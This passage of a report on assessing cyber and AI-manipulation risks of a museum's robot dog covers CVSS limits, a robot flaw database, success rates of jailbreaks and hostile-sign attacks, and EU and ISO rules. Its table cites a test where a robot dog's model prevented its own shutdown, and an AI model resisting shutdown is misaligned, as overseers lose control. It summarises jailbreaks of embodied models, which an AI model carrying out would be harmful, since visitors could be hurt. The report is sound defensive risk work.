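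To demonstrate the replaced picture, the researchers showed the operator an empty corridor while the robot was actually beside a staircase. Its score comes from two sums. CVSS gives a high impact a weight of 0.56, and this flaw has a high impact on all three kinds of damage:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.56)^3\right] = 5.87$$

The ease of attack multiplies four weights, for an attacker on the same local network, low complexity, low privileges and no action by the user:

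$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.62 \times 0.77 \times 0.62 \times 0.85 = 2.07$$

Together they make 7.94, which CVSS rounds up to 8.0.

Neither calculation includes the staircase. Each flaw would get the same score in a robot on a laboratory bench, a 70-kilogram robot above a crowded hall, or a security camera that can't move. The password flaw scores a full point higher only because Campazas-Vega and colleagues judged that guessing the password could affect parts beyond the flawed component and that replacing the picture could not. If they had judged that replacing the picture could also affect other parts, the falsified picture would have scored 9.0 too.

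CVSS also gives the same score, 5.7, to two flaws with different consequences. One lets an attacker watch the camera feed, which invades privacy, and the other lets an attacker cut the feed, so that a person who may be steering the robot down a flight of steps can no longer see where it is going. The scores are equal because each flaw does serious damage of only one kind.

CVSS also suits software better than model behaviour. A flaw in a login page can be exploited every time under the same conditions, whereas a sign may redirect a model in a quarter of attempts. The assessor can record that an attack is complex, but not how often it succeeds. CVSS doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to try the attack, either.

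FIRST, which maintains CVSS, released version 4 in November 2023 with an option for recording a danger to human safety. The base scores that makers and databases usually publish don't include it, so the museum's assessor would have to add it. The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which Sabouri mentions, extends CVSS with factors specific to robots and their surroundings.

### The database of December 2026

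The public list of software flaws, known as CVE, provides little more than a number, a short description and references for each flaw. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an earlier collection, gave the lack of information on impact and fixes as a reason for building a separate database for robots. The Robotic Hacking Community opened another database on 2 December 2026, also meant to supply this missing information. It covers robots, drones and the AI software behind them.

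Modern Robotics reports that attackers could exploit 897 of its 1,134 assessed records, or 79%, over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. It judges that 81 of the 255 records specifically on robots, or 32%, could seriously affect physical safety.

The museum needs that last figure, which a CVSS score can't supply, but it is based on the group's judgement of what could happen, not on injuries or attacks. The figures count reported flaws, so they don't show that four in five attacks on robots come over a network.

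VicOne, which sells robot security and so benefits when robots look insecure, helped to build the database. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, describes the community's event as the work of researchers from a VicOne laboratory. The figures are still usable, since each record should lead back to a published flaw that others can check. But VicOne's interest is a reason to treat the 32% with more caution than the 79%, because the 32% depends more on opinion.

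### What an attack success rate counts

Studies of multimodal models usually report an attack success rate, but they count different events as a success. A model may write a harmful plan that the robot's software then rejects. The robot may start to carry out the plan and fail. It may also complete the movement without touching anyone. For harm by collision, the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{contact}) = P(\text{plan}) \times P(\text{movement} \mid \text{plan}) \times P(\text{contact} \mid \text{movement})$$

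In the test from *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, 18 of 20 harmful requests got past the safety checks and the robot completed 12. The success rate could therefore be accurately reported as either 90% or 60%. Neither figure is the chance of an injury, which also depends on whether anyone is near the robot.

Some attacks cause harm without physical contact. An attack that gets the robot to photograph a staff timetable has succeeded, for example, but a test that measures only contact would miss it. An assessor should decide what counts as harm before reading the success rates, and then look for tests that measured it.

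The number of attempts behind each success matters just as much. If a wording works 5% of the time and a visitor can try 20 independent versions of it, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A success rate that allows ten rewordings per request therefore can't be compared directly with one that allows a single try. Some models also choose what the attacker wants even without an attack, so that baseline rate has to be subtracted.

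A test without any successes is easy to overrate. If an attack truly works with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 100 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time, set that expression to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

So 100 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. With 180 attempts a year, there could still be about five successful manipulations at the museum annually. The highest rate compatible with no successes is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a single success.

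The same reasoning applies to the hardware tests on the wheeled Jackal robot. RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks, but its true failure rate could be as high as 8%. Without the guard, all 35 attacks succeeded, and their true success rate could be as low as 92%.

These limits assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of attacks the robot will face. Repeated trials with the same picture are not independent, and a robot that resists one poster in 3,000 trials may still obey a different one. Real attackers also change their methods after a failure.

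The following table lists tests by the robot's body and setting. It includes tests of protections, because protections affect whether a bad command leads to harm.

| Body | Setting | Trials | Event counted | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | Hardware | 35 per kind of request | Robot carried out the harmful action | Robey and colleagues |
| Go2 | Hardware | Not reported | Visible change in behaviour | Antipov, on BT6 |
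| Robot dog | Hardware; simulation | 10; 100 | Model prevented its own shutdown | Palisade Research |
| Go1 | Simulation | 80 per condition, judging by the percentages | Planner chose the attacker's destination | *StepTrigger* |
| G1 | Simulation; hardware | 5,000 per search method; 7 selected cases | Safety filter failed | Bao and colleagues |
| Go2 and G1 | Hardware | About 10 per condition | Robot dodged rolling balls | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
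| A1 and ANYmal C | Simulation; hardware | 2,400; 20 per setting | Robot broke a safety limit | *SafeMind* |
| Jackal (wheels) | Simulation; hardware | 210 per attack; 35 | Robot carried out an unsafe plan | Ravichandran and colleagues |
| TurtleBot3 (wheels) | Simulation | 100 per label and model | Robot sent to the wrong zone | Dorzhiev |
| Two-armed robot | Hardware | 864 | Model refused or went ahead | Sun and colleagues |
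| Robot arm | Photographs only | 5,400, from 180 situations per model | Answer followed the note | Samarakoon and colleagues |

Most of the tests with many trials were run in simulation or on robots without legs. Only Robey and colleagues give a success rate for outsiders manipulating a language model on a physical legged robot, and that model was GPT-3.5. Palisade's ten hardware trials had no outside attacker. None of these tests measured how hard a robot would hit a person, so the museum has to estimate that from the robot's weight and speed.

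### Deciding what to accept

Because the museum can't show that its model will resist nearly every visitor, it does better to limit what a successful manipulation can do. If all twelve waypoints are away from exits and stairs, a visitor who tricks the robot into going to the wrong one causes only a nuisance, however often it happens. The museum could also let only staff request pictures. Neither measure depends on an estimate of the attack success rate.

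The museum should not accept the risk of putting a robot with a known root-access flaw on the visitors' Wi-Fi, because an intruder could bypass the waypoint list as well as the model. It might accept that a false shouted warning can stop the robot, because the alternative is a robot that ignores real warnings.

Sabouri recommends keeping a written record of each decision to accept a risk, particularly the risk of attacks on cameras and other sensors. The survey rates defences against those attacks at 4 to 5 on a nine-point scale of technical maturity, below the 7 it requires for use in the field. It rates encryption and login checks at 7 to 9. The record should state the possible harm, the available protections and their limits, the restrictions on where and how the robot works, and the events that call for a new assessment.

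Those events include incidents, major software updates, a change of task and a move to another building. A cloud model's provider can also update it without any change to the robot's own software, so the museum's integrator should either keep the model version fixed or repeat the tests whenever it changes. A new exhibition may also justify another test, since ordinary objects in view can change whether a model refuses a request.

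Staff also need a plan for a suspected attack. Cutting the connection at once, which may be right for an office computer, could make a robot fall if it is on stairs or changing its gait. The survey advises first bringing the robot into a safe posture, when conditions permit, and keeping the logs. The museum should not set the acceptable level of risk by convenience alone, because the robot could hurt visitors, who have no part in these decisions.

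### The rules in December 2026

No finished ISO standard is written for legged robots that have to balance. The proposal for a new one, published by the British manufacturing trade association MTA, describes the gaps in existing standards. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

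The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft on 21 June 2025, according to Serbia's standards institute. ISO now lists it as a committee draft under review. DIN, the German standards body, gives 9 January 2026 as the start of the project to adopt it as a European standard. The draft isn't binding, but an assessor can use it as a guide.

The finished standard would probably not cover the museum either, because it is limited to industrial environments. According to ISO, a related draft for other mobile robots defines these as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 likewise does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025). The European project also excludes hazards from explosive atmospheres and nuclear sites, although inspecting dangerous plants is one of the main uses of robot dogs.

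ISO 25785-1 covers the robot itself. The related draft leaves the integration of robots into particular applications to a later part. If ISO does the same for balancing robots, an integrator who connects a different model will have to wait for a later part of ISO 25785.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law, but it will not replace the older Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027. HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026* summarises the most relevant new requirement, which is that interference by malicious third parties must not make a machine's control system cause a dangerous situation. The regulation limits this to attempts that the maker could reasonably foresee. After the published demonstrations, a maker would find it hard to argue that a hostile sign was unforeseeable, but no court has decided whether manipulating a model through its inputs counts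 as interference with a control system.

The regulation also covers changes made after sale. Makers must consider in their original risk assessment how a machine is meant to evolve, so they are responsible for planned model updates. Anyone else who makes an unplanned change takes on the maker's duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective devices or measures to keep it stable. This can include a museum that replaces the model for its own use. Replacing the model would not transfer these duties if the machine needed no such devices or measures, even if the new model were easier to deceive.

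The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. This also applies to robots they have already sold. The Act's main security requirements start on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must deal with flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

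The Act counts remote processing, such as a cloud model, as part of the robot if the maker designed it, or had it designed, and the robot needs it for one of its functions. A general-purpose model that the museum rents from another company probably doesn't qualify. A maker who builds such a model into the product still has to check that it doesn't compromise the robot's security.

Changing the robot's model later triggers the Act's duties again if the change affects the robot's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An integrator who makes such a change and then sells the robot legally becomes its manufacturer. A museum that makes the same change but keeps the robot doesn't take on that legal role, which leaves a gap in the Act, though the Machinery Regulation may still apply.
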